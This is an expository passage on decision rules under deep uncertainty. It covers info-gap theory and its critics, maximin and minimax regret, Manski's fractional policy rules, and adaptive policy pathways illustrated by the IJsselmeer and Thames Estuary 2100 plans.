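Ben-Haim recommends info-gap for problems where even the best models and data are highly uncertain. If people understand a system well, he says, they can use probabilities or a single forecast. But under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, and info-gap planners measure everything from it. Sniedovich, who calls info-gap "voodoo decision theory", compares this in his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* to feeding a rumour into a model and expecting a reliable decision.

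Sniedovich also proves that a decision's robustness does not depend on how far the uncertainty extends beyond the horizon at which the decision fails. If the town's planners believed that rainfall could be at most 300 millimetres below the forecast, and then learned that it could be 600 below, the wells would still score 2 and the reservoir 1.

His numerical example is an investor who divides a sum between two securities and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths into the first security and two fifths into the second. This meets the requirement as long as the true pair of returns is within a distance of about 7.2 of the estimate. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an equal split, which meets the requirement for errors up to about 14.1. As the first estimate rises from 10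 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the recommended share of the first security rises from zero to 100 percent. An investor who was only guessing at the returns would have no good reason to prefer any of these portfolios to the others.

The investor also has to decide how to compare errors in the two returns. In Sniedovich's example, an error of 1 counts the same in either return. If the investor knew much less about the first security than the second, it would make sense to allow for larger errors in the first return, and the most robust portfolio would change.

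Ben-Haim's defence, in his lecture notes, is that high robustness justifies a decision if the nested sets represent how the real system can vary. He has also presented theorems that a robust plan is more likely to survive than the plan that looks best on the estimate. The water example shows how this can be true. To supply 60 million litres, the reservoir needs at least 800 millimetres of rain and the wells need at least 700. Any rainfall that is enough for the reservoir is also enough for the wells, so the wells are at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. This ranking would hold even if the forecast of 900 millimetres were a wild guess.

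That argument works because both plans depend on the same quantity and both get steadily worse as rainfall drops. A third plan, C, combines a small local source with a contract to buy water in severe droughts. If the town needs 60 million litres, plan C fails when the rainfall shortfall is between 80 and 150 millimetres. Beyond 150 millimetres the contract begins, and the town always has enough. Plan C has a robustness of 0.8, the lowest of the three, yet it succeeds in every drought in which the wells would fall short.

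The wells are more likely than plan C to meet the requirement only if a shortfall between 80 and 150 millimetres is more likely than one over 200. Planners may well believe this if they trust the forecast to be roughly right, but they have no reason to if they think the forecast is worthless.

Some users of info-gap have added an assumption of this kind. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes a 2009 paper on flood management in which Jim Hall and a co-author assume that values become "increasingly unlikely" farther from the estimate. In 2010, Hall and another co-author assumed that the true value would be clustered to some extent around a central estimate, though the size of the cluster was unknown. Sniedovich replies that neither assumption appears in Ben-Haim's books, which present the theory as free of probabilities and likelihoods.

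Keith Hayes and three colleagues reached a similar view in a 2013 paper. In passages Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they write that info-gap users appeal to plausibility in an ad hoc way that contradicts the theory's core premise. They do not rule out further use of the method, but they ask anyone who applies it to explain why it should give useful answers in that particular case, instead of just asserting that it deals with severe uncertainty.

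The philosopher Jan Sprenger linked robust satisficing to the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. In another of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich objects that this treats robust satisficing as a direct implication of the principle. Precaution is a good reason to want a margin of safety, but that does not mean planners should measure the margin from an estimate they distrust. For a town that feared severe drought, precaution might favour plan C.

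Hayes and colleagues' position is the most reasonable of these. Sniedovich's objection rules out using info-gap with an arbitrary estimate and no further argument. It has much less force when planners can show that their options get steadily worse as the same error grows, or when they have grounds for thinking that small errors are more likely than large ones. In the second case they rely on a judgement about likelihood, though a much weaker one than a full set of probabilities.

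### Info-gap and RDM on the same problem

Robust Decision Making does not depend on a single estimate, but it has a similar weakness. For example, analysts might test the three water plans on shortfalls spread evenly over a range and count how often each plan supplies 60 million litres.

| | Info-gap robustness | Passes, shortfalls of 0–200 mm | Passes, shortfalls of 0–400 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reservoir | 1 | 50% | 25% |
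| B: wells | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| C: local source and contract | 0.8 | 65% | 82.5% |

Both methods favour the wells with the narrower range, but with the wider range RDM favours plan C, which ranks last by info-gap robustness. The RDM ranking depends on how far the analysts think rainfall could drop. Info-gap planners do not have to decide that, but as a result they ignore how plan C performs in a severe drought.

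Hall and Lempert, who had each worked on one of the methods, joined four other researchers to compare them on climate policy, and published the results in 2012. According to Sniedovich's review of their 2011 draft, they considered four strategies for greenhouse gas emissions and 2,662 possible futures, each a combination of values for four uncertain quantities. They calculated the results with a modified version of DICE-07, a model that links the climate and the economy. Their version included the possible collapse of a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold.

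The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differed in the order of the analysis, in how they treated gains and losses, and in how they used imprecise information about probabilities. They also wrote that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to help people judge for themselves. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim presents info-gap differently, telling readers in his books to choose the most robust option. But in a passage from his 2006 book that Sniedovich quotes, Ben-Haim also writes that exploring different requirements can lead decision-makers to change their earlier preferences, which is close to what Hall and colleagues describe.

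Sniedovich also asks why anyone would search only around an estimate when there were just 2,662 futures to check. Testing four strategies in each future gives 10,648 results, which a computer can compare directly. He is right that a full search was possible and would have provided more information. But to choose a strategy, the researchers would still have had to decide how much a failure in an unlikely future should count against a failure in a likely one. Info-gap robustness is more useful as an addition to a full search, because it measures how far wrong the forecast would have to be before the first failure.

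## How do maximin and minimax regret choose?

Info-gap theory is a form of maximin, but planners can also apply maximin directly and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Neither rule requires them to know how likely any future is. Both rules are cautious, but they often lead to different decisions because planners use maximin to avoid bad outcomes and minimax regret to avoid large mistakes, which can include missing a good opportunity.

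### Worst outcomes and largest mistakes

Abraham Wald developed maximin for statisticians who understood probability as a long-run frequency. They would not give a probability to a single unknown fact, but they still had to recommend what to do about it. Leonard Savage, whose later theorem about preferences supports the Bayesian case, proposed the regret version in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) recalls that he thought the idea was Wald's until Wald disowned it. Savage preferred to call the quantity "loss", because "regret" sounded emotional to him and implied that people always find out what they missed.

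The table below applies both rules to the town's three sea walls. Regrets are measured from the best payoff under each rate of rise, which is 100 for slow, 65 for middling and 60 for fast.

| | Regret, slow rise | Regret, middling rise | Regret, fast rise | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 5 | 110 | 110 | −50 |
| High wall | 60 | 15 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Expandable wall | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

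A council using maximin would build the high wall, because it is the only wall that guarantees a payoff of 40. A council using minimax regret would build the expandable wall, because its payoff is never more than 30 below that of the best choice. The high wall has a large regret under slow rise, when the town would have paid for protection it did not need. Maximin planners ignore that regret because they compare only the walls' worst payoffs.

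Savage thought maximin was untenable for statistics, and he used the example of a ladder that may be defective to explain why. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A maximin planner throws the ladder away, and Savage objected that no test could change that decision. Suppose a free test catches 99 per cent of defective ladders and never rejects a sound one. If the ladder is defective, the expected loss from relying on the test is 1.09, slightly more than the certain loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away, so the maximin planner ignores the test. A minimax-regret planner relies on it, because the expected regret of doing so is at most 0.09, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

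A payment that does not depend on the decision can also change what a maximin planner does. Suppose the national government promises the town compensation worth 50 if the sea rises fast, whichever wall it has built. The worst payoffs become 0 for the low wall, 40 for the high wall and 65 for the expandable one, so the council switches to the expandable wall. The regrets stay the same, because the payment raises every wall's payoff under fast rise by the same amount. If the council's aim is to guarantee a minimum, a maximin planner could fairly reply that compensation makes fast rise less dangerous, so the town can worry more about other futures.

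Minimax regret can also give poor advice. Savage imagined an even-money bet of five dollars, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting the bet and losing has a regret of five dollars, and so does refusing it and missing a win. Tossing a fair coin to decide makes the largest regret as small as possible. Yet Savage expected almost anyone to regard a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment, so a planner who tossed the coin would be ignoring something everybody knew. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly when the largest regret was small compared with what other serious options might lose. People could then tell a critic that they had little to lose by following it.

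### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth option to the council, a storm barrier across the bay. Its payoffs would be −100 under slow rise, 20 under middling rise and 200 under fast rise. Maximin planners reject it because of the −100 and still build the high wall. For minimax-regret planners, the barrier adds 140 to the regret of every wall under fast rise, because it raises the best payoff in that future from 60 to 200.

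| | Largest regret without the barrier | Largest regret with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 110 | 250 |
| High wall | 60 | 140 |
| Expandable wall | 30 | 170 |
| Barrier | – | 200 |

The council would reject the barrier, but having it on the list would make the council switch to building the high wall. This is called menu dependence, because the choice between two options depends on what else is on the list. Regret thresholds in Robust Decision Making have the same weakness.

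The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in the 1950s. In Savage's version of the objection, a shopper is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and buys a duck instead. In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. One of the axioms he published in 1954 requires that adding an option not change how a planner ranks the others. The economist Ken Binmore regards this condition as indispensable.

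There is also a practical worry that whoever draws up the list can influence the decision. A contractor who wanted to build the high wall could propose the barrier, knowing the council would reject it.

Savage answered Chernoff by defending minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say which option is best, either because they do not believe in the necessary probabilities or because their own are too vague. He agreed that it would be absurd to say that the rule identifies the best option, but he knew of nobody who said so. A planner who ranked options consistently, and met one other condition of rationality, would in effect already have probabilities and would not need the rule. By 1971 Savage had lost faith even in this modest defence, and he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

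His other answer was that menu dependence is less strange in a group. A banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. Savage proposed a version of minimax regret for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each member works out the expected utility of every option and how far it falls short of that member's favourite. The group then chooses the option whose largest shortfall across members is smallest.

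This gives the council a way to decide without choosing whose estimate to use. The hotel owners, who think fast rise is less likely, would think the town gave up 2.5 in expected utility by building the expandable wall. The families in the low-lying streets would think it gave up 6.7 by building the low wall. Both sides rate the high wall much lower, so the group would choose the expandable wall. Savage admitted that his rule was "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or twenty do. The rule also assumes that both sides accept the same payoffs, and hotel owners who care about their sea view may not.

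Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, identifies ambiguity, the economists' term for deep uncertainty, with menu dependence, meaning choices that depend on irrelevant alternatives. On this approach, an observer can tell that people perceive ambiguity when their choices change with the list of options, but this doesn't show that choosing this way is wise.

A further defence is that every rule for choosing without probabilities lacks some attractive property. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves this with three options.

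| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that futures 2 and 3 are a single future and that only A and B are available. A then yields 2 and 1, while B yields 1 and 2. Planners with no idea which future is more likely should be indifferent between them. Neither splitting one future into two nor adding C should change that. Exchanging futures 1 and 3 turns B into C, so planners should be indifferent between those two as well. They should therefore be indifferent between A and C. But C is better than A in future 2 and just as good in the others, so they should prefer C.

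At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. Gustafsson rejects the assumption that dividing a future makes no difference. His proof is only a partial defense of minimax regret, because the rule violates two of the conditions. It is menu-dependent, and it can treat two options as equal when one is better in some future and worse in none. Maximin also has this second fault. Savage's remedy was to discard any option that is worse than another in some future and better in none.

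Menu dependence is a serious fault when people with their own interests can add options to the list, as they can with sea walls. It matters much less when the options are all the ways of dividing something between two fixed alternatives. A mixture never does better than the better of the two alternatives, so adding one to the list does not change the regret of the other options.

### Dividing people between two policies

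In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski considers a government that has to choose between an existing policy, whose results it knows, and a new one. The government can also give the new policy to a randomly chosen part of the population. Manski shows that under minimax regret, it should always divide the population if it does not know which policy is better.

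Suppose that giving the new policy to everyone would change average welfare by somewhere between −20 and +30. Let s be the share of people who receive it. If the effect is +30, the best choice is to give it to everyone, and the government regrets leaving out the rest:

regret if the effect is +30 = 30 × (1 − s)

If the effect is −20, the best choice is to give it to nobody:

regret if the effect is −20 = 20 × s

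Effects between these extremes produce smaller regrets, so the government only has to consider these two. Increasing the share makes the first regret smaller and the second larger. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

30 × (1 − s) = 20 × s, so s = 30/50 = 60 per cent

| Share receiving the new policy | Welfare change if effect is +30 | Welfare change if effect is −20 | Largest regret |
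|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 60% | +18 | −12 | 12 |
| 100% | +30 | −20 | 20 |

Maximin planners look for the best guaranteed result, which is zero, so they keep the existing policy for everyone. Planners who maximise expected welfare give the new policy to everyone if its expected effect is positive and to nobody if it is negative, because each extra recipient adds that effect to the total. If they think +30 and −20 are equally likely, the expected effect is +5, so everyone receives the new policy. Only minimax-regret planners divide the population, and although they are cautious, they give most people the untried policy.

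In general, the share is the possible gain divided by the difference between the best and worst effects. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) extends the result to two policies with uncertain effects. Manski argues for minimax regret because if a choice's largest regret is small, the choice is close to the best one in every possible state of the world.

The share depends heavily on the range of effects considered. If an enthusiast persuaded the government that the effect could be as high as +80, the share would rise to 80 per cent, even if an effect that large was barely credible. The planners still have to decide which effects are credible enough to include, even though they don't assign probabilities to them.

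New evidence can narrow the range. In an example from Manski's 2009 paper, pupils on the usual middle-school curriculum complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. A district is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school, and knows only that the average with the programme must be between 0 and 4 years. The formula gives the programme to 32.5 per cent of pupils. A year later, 90 per cent of those pupils have passed their first year, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40 per cent. As more results arrive, the share rises to 50 and then 70 per cent. After four years the district knows that the average is 3.1, and it gives the programme to everyone. Each group gets the division that minimises regret given what the district knows at the time, and the district learns from the comparison without making any group worse off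 for the benefit of later ones.

Expected-utility planners sometimes divide a population too. Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005) describes an invented disease, x-pox, with two treatments, only one of which works. Everyone who does not receive the right one dies. The planners think treatment B has a 70 per cent chance of being the one that works. If they maximise the expected number of survivors, they give B to everyone and accept a 30 per cent chance that the whole population dies. If they measure welfare by the logarithm of the survival rate, which makes losing everybody infinitely bad, they give B to 70 per cent of people and the other treatment to the rest.

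Maximin planners would also divide this population. Giving each treatment to half the people guarantees that half survive, and no other division guarantees as many. The old policy was already safe, so they refused to divide people between it and the new one. With x-pox, neither treatment is safe alone, and each works exactly when the other fails. Maximin planners therefore mix options to limit harm, while minimax-regret planners also mix them to avoid missing a gain.

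Some people object that dividing a population treats equals unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of receiving each policy, even if they end up with different ones. Societies accept this for random tax audits and jury service, but may not accept it for every policy. Division is also sometimes impossible. Governments could apply different carbon emissions rules to different firms, but all the emissions would affect the same climate.

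The town cannot build 60 per cent of one wall and 40 per cent of another, but it could choose between walls by lottery. Giving the high wall a one-in-seven chance and the expandable wall the rest would reduce the largest expected regret from 30 to about 26, though the town would still end up with one wall and that wall's regret. Manski's division is more useful than a lottery because its gains and losses occur together and offset each other.

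### When more data cannot settle the question

The school district eventually learned the programme's effect, but often no amount of data would be enough to learn an effect exactly. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies such cases. An effect is partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. The paper's main example is a government considering a policy that other countries have tried. Suppose the government can assume that the effect at home is within 10 points of the effect in the most similar country. Even if it knew that the effect there was exactly 5, the effect at home could be anywhere from −5 to 15.

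They first ask which decision rules are admissible. A decision rule is a plan that specifies what to do for every result the data might show. It is admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. This test normally eliminates many bad plans, but under partial identification it eliminates none, not even bizarre ones, at least when the errors in the data follow a bell curve. For some results the effect could be positive or negative, so a plan that adopts the policy more often will do better if the effect is positive and worse if it is negative.

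Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the optimal choice under maximin is to ignore all the data and keep the existing policy. Any plan that sometimes adopts the new policy risks doing harm if the effect is negative, and never adopting it removes that risk, as in Savage's ladder example. If both policies have unknown effects that could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically gives no guidance, because every plan has an equally bad worst case.

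Minimax-regret planners do use the data, but the rule may not determine exactly how. In the example of the similar country, whether it does depends on how far the policy's effect at home could differ from its effect there. If the possible difference is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, there is a single best plan, which is to adopt the policy for everyone if a weighted average of the foreign estimates is positive and for nobody otherwise. If the possible difference is greater, infinitely many plans achieve the lowest possible maximum regret, because any blend of two such plans also achieves it.

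Each of these plans randomises for some results, giving the policy to a randomly chosen part of the population. The proof covers plans that rely on one weighted combination of the data and never become less favourable to the policy as that combination rises. Planners could avoid an open lottery only with an unnatural plan that used some irrelevant detail of the data in place of a random draw.

The plans can differ considerably. Under one, the share of people receiving the policy rises in a straight line from zero to 100 per cent as the estimate rises, and stays there. Under another, the share follows a smooth curve that never reaches zero or 100 per cent. With figures based on an earlier empirical study, a government that estimated an effect of 19 would give the policy to everyone under the straight-line plan and to about 91 per cent of people under the other. Both plans have the same largest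 regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line plan because it randomises over the narrowest range of results, and policymakers may be reluctant to treat similar people differently. That is a sensible way to choose, but it relies on a consideration that is not part of minimax regret.

### Preferring a mixture

Some economists define caution partly as a liking for mixtures. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a counterpart of the Γ-minimax rule that uses utilities instead of losses. Under this rule, people choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility across their set of probability distributions. One of the rule's axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that people who are indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

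Suppose one investment pays 10 if the sea rises fast and nothing otherwise, and another pays nothing if the sea rises fast and 10 otherwise. If the chance of a fast rise is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the lowest expected payoff of each investment is 3. Putting half the money into each pays 5 for certain. An expected-utility planner who thinks the two investments are equally good, and whose utility is proportional to payoff, would gain nothing by splitting the money.

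People who are averse to uncertainty don't always divide their resources. If Gilboa and Schmeidler's planners thought the expected effect of Manski's new policy could be anywhere from −20 to +30, they would give it to nobody, as maximin planners would. The uncertainty aversion axiom applies to options that people like equally, and these planners prefer the safe policy. An observer who knew only that planners were cautious could not predict whether they would divide their resources or leave everything where it was.

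How cautious the choice is also depends on how wide a set of probabilities people allow. If the council thought the chance of fast rise was between 10 and 50 per cent, with slow rise still twice as likely as middling rise, the lowest expected payoffs would be 18.3 for the low wall, 45 for the high wall and 52.5 for the expandable one. The council would build the expandable wall, as under minimax regret. If it raised the upper end of the range above about 67 per cent, it would build the high wall, as under maximin.

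## How do adaptive policy pathways keep later choices open?

Under the rules described so far, planners usually choose only once. The expandable wall was an exception, because the town could raise it later if the sea rose fast. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP) is a method for planning with such options, in which planners work out sequences of measures, choose the first step, and state in advance what would make them take the next one. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed the method for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). British planners had already used similar ideas to protect London from the sea.

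### When a measure stops working

The Dutch work began after a new generation of national climate scenarios forced officials to change regulations and update plans based on the old ones. According to Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, this made planners want a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. They began to ask how much change a measure could withstand before it failed.

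A measure's adaptation tipping point is the condition at which it no longer meets its objective. For a sea wall, this might be a certain rise in sea level. Planners need scenarios only to estimate the measure's sell-by date, which is when that condition will arrive. A rough date is enough, such as "in about 50 years, but not before 40 or after 60".

New defences take years to plan and build, so planners have to act before the tipping point. They monitor an indicator, called a signpost, and start the next step when it reaches a set value, called a trigger. Suppose the town's low wall stops meeting its safety standard once the sea has risen by 40 centimetres, and replacing it takes 15 years. The latest safe trigger is:

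trigger = tipping point − (lead time × rate of rise)

| Rate of rise | Trigger | Trigger reached | Tipping point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 32.5 cm | year 65 | year 80 |
| 10 mm a year | 25 cm | year 25 | year 40 |

These figures are invented, but they show a limit of the method. The tipping point is 40 centimetres in any scenario, while the right trigger depends on how fast the sea is rising. If the council sets the trigger at 32.5 centimetres and the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, the new wall will be seven and a half years late. If the council sets the trigger at 25 centimetres and the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the council will start building 15 years earlier than necessary. It can reduce both errors by monitoring the rate of rise as well as the level.

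### Joining two methods

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) combines two earlier methods. In the first, adaptation pathways, analysts draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure, each terminus is a tipping point, and at the transfer stations planners can switch to another measure. In an example by Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and measure C would do so in every scenario except one. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again.

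In adaptive policymaking, the second method, planners start with a single basic plan and identify how it could fail. They take some precautions immediately, such as hedging against uncertain harms. They also prepare actions to protect the plan, correct it, or exploit an opportunity, but wait for a trigger before using them. If the plan's assumptions clearly no longer hold, they reassess the whole plan.

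A pathways map shows possible sequences of actions, but not how to turn them into a plan. Adaptive policymaking provides a plan and a monitoring system, but gives little help with ordering actions or deciding whether to hedge against a problem now or wait and watch for it.

In the combined method, planners first define success and list the main uncertainties. They test the current policy against a range of futures, collect possible measures, and estimate when each one would stop meeting the goals. After discarding the ineffective measures, they assemble the rest into pathways and select a few that suit people with different priorities. They then add signposts, triggers and corrective actions. The final plan must state what to do now, including any steps needed to keep later options open, and what can wait.

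### Fresh water from the IJsselmeer

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake in the Rhine delta that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success over the next hundred years as no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea would rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population, then 16 million, could fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

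The study estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years. The table shows some of the measures that could follow it, with costs on the study's scale from 0 to 3.

| Measure | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the lake's level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Raise the level by 0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | 1 |
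| Raise the level by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | 1 |
| Raise the level by 1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | 2 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | after 2100 | 2 |

The analysts removed routes that made little sense, such as starting with the largest measure, which the country might never need and could still adopt later. They then drew preferred routes for three kinds of people: those who want the government to control the water, those who put nature and equality first, and those who trust markets and technology. The routes separated later, but all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step, so they could agree on what to do next without agreeing on what to do for the rest of the century.

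The lake might eventually have to rise by as much as 1.5 metres, but not before about 2080. To keep that option open, Haasnoot and colleagues suggested planning rules that would allow only adaptable buildings outside the ring of dikes. They also suggested researching hardier crops and, whenever old sluices and dams needed replacing, building new ones to suit a different water level.

This was a first test with many simplifications. No computer model of the lower Rhine was fast enough to simulate all the routes, so the analysts relied on expert judgement and earlier results. Newer modelling suggested that the current policy might meet the once-in-ten-years target for about 50 years, not 30. Planners who monitor the lake can postpone the next step, so an error of that size matters less to them than it could to someone following a fixed timetable.

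The Dutch government used pathways in its Delta Programme for flood protection and fresh water. For the IJsselmeer region, it chose a permanent reserve of 20 centimetres of water in the lakes and measures to save water. Later options include increasing the reserve to 40 to 50 centimetres, sending more of the Rhine's water to the IJsselmeer, and accepting shortages.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's tidal defences include the Thames Barrier, several smaller barriers, and 350 kilometres of walls and embankments, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The government approved the plan for the estuary in 2012, and the Agency, which manages flood risk in England, leads it. The Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* divides the work into three phases. Until 2035, the Agency and its partners maintain the existing defences and prepare for later work. Between 2035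 and 2050, they raise the defences, and by 2040 they choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the Thames Barrier. In the third phase, they have that option working by 2070 and make further upgrades to other defences before 2100.

Every five years the Environment Agency checks indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, such as the rate of sea-level rise, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes in the estuary. It revises the plan every ten years. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed in the first full revision.

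| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choose the Barrier's long-term future | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Main options for the Barrier | upgrade it at Woolwich, or build a new one at Long Reach | all options, including flood storage and a new barrier at Gravesend Reach |

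The monitoring gave the Agency reason to hurry because it showed that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster, though most were still in good condition. The sea-level finding drew on records that the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) describes as among the longest in the UK. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but work to meet it has to begin by 2030 because of the longer planning time.

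The Agency gives these deadlines as years, based on current projections. Whether the defences are adequate depends on the height of the water, so the years will change again if the projections do. The Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, but the 2023 plan remains the latest full revision.

The revision also kept more options open. In 2012 two options for the Barrier looked best, but the new economic review found that the options now differed much less in costs and benefits. The Agency will reassess all the options by 2030.

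These options need land. *Thames Estuary Asset Management team 2100 programme* lists safeguarding "areas of land required for future improvements to flood defence" among the activities until 2035. In English planning, safeguarding usually means restricting development that would obstruct a future project, while the owner keeps the land. Unless the owner receives compensation, the loss falls on the owner and on anyone who would have lived or worked in buildings there. If the government buys the land, taxpayers bear more of the loss.

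That cost could be considerable, because many people want to build there. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the population of the plan area grew by 14 per cent between 2012 and 2022, and that the government sees the outer estuary as a prime area for growth. Some of the land will presumably have to stay clear beyond 2035, since the decision on the Barrier is not due until 2040. The public gains flexibility by limiting what landowners can do with their land, which is one reason to ask whether keeping options open can be a form of power over others.

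The plan does not protect everyone equally either. In parts of the outer estuary, the Agency expects flood risk to increase and intends to help communities cope with it.

### Lock-in and the cost of changing route

A decision creates lock-in when it makes later alternatives impossible or much more expensive. For example, to prevent floods as the sea rises, the Dutch could let the IJsselmeer rise too, so that excess water still drains out by gravity, or they could hold the lake at its present level with large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water, which would remove several options for dealing with drought.

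Lock-in can also be financial. The transfer cost is what planners pay to move from one measure to the next, including the cost of altering or removing what they built before. Suppose the town's low wall costs £10 million, and replacing it with a high one would cost £35 million, including £5 million for demolition. An expandable wall costs £18 million, and raising it later would cost another £15 million. The expandable wall therefore costs £8 million more at first but reduces the transfer cost by £20 million. Whether that is a good investment depends on how likely the town is to need the extra height, and how soon.

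Transfer costs usefully correct the metro map, where every change of line looks equally easy. But few studies calculate what flexibility is worth. In their 2024 review of 238 papers, Haasnoot and colleagues found 36 that evaluated pathways quantitatively. Only five of these used real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to choose later.

### Waiting for a clear signal

Adaptive plans depend on somebody noticing in time that conditions have changed. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts that measure how well a system is performing, such as flood damage, from those that measure outside conditions, such as sea level. Politicians may find flood damage more convincing, but serious floods are rare and have several causes, so a trend in the damage can take a long time to appear. Outside conditions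 usually give an earlier and clearer signal.

The 2018 study simulated Dutch weather under a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100 to find when a statistical test would detect the change. In half of the simulated records, a trend in summer drought became significant at the 5 per cent level between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow became detectable around 2035 to 2045, and a change in sea level would probably be detectable by 2035. Trends in the extreme river flows that cause floods are much harder to detect in time, so the researchers suggest using average summer flow as one substitute.

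Even the substitute may be too slow, because large flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to complete. If planners waited for a signal between 2035 and 2045, the defences would be ready between 2055 and 2075. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend acting in stages. A weak signal can be enough to start research or preparation, while an expensive project normally needs a stronger one. They accept that when being late would be disastrous, planners sometimes have to build before any clear signal arrives. In those cases planners still have to judge how likely the danger is, even with monitoring.

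The Delta Programme appointed ten experts to watch for signals. They gave an early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate, and the programme responded with more research but did not change the plan or speed it up. This fit the staged approach, but it also shows how much discretion decision-makers still have after a warning.

### Triggers that nobody wants to set

Some triggers are political because they determine how much harm people will accept. For *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues interviewed six people involved with the IJsselmeer, from national and regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farming organisation. The interviewees could name things to monitor but struggled to give exact values. One trigger was that the lake's water supply "frequently" fell short of what the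 region required, although nobody had specified how often that was or how much the region was entitled to. The nature organisation wanted no decline in species, but warned that by the time anyone noticed one, it would be too late.

Most of the exact values that people did give were ones politicians had already agreed, such as the 20-centimetre reserve, or ones interest groups favoured. Hermans and colleagues explain that officials may prefer vague targets because these give them more flexibility. But vagueness weakens an important part of the method, because a trigger is supposed to commit people to act before the pressure to delay becomes strong. If the trigger is vague, they can reopen the whole argument when the time comes.

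Precise triggers are also rare in the research. Of the 238 papers in the 2024 review, 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 defined values that would trigger action, typically inside a computer model.

### Plans whose later steps never come

By 2024 planners had used pathways in countries including the Netherlands, Britain, New Zealand, Australia, the United States and Bangladesh, and many governments recommended them in official guidance. Use was still limited in poorer countries, and much of the work was theoretical. Of the 167 papers with a case study, 68 involved stakeholders, and even those did not necessarily lead to a plan. The review also cites a 2023 assessment of 61 coastal regions, which found studies resembling pathways in only eight.

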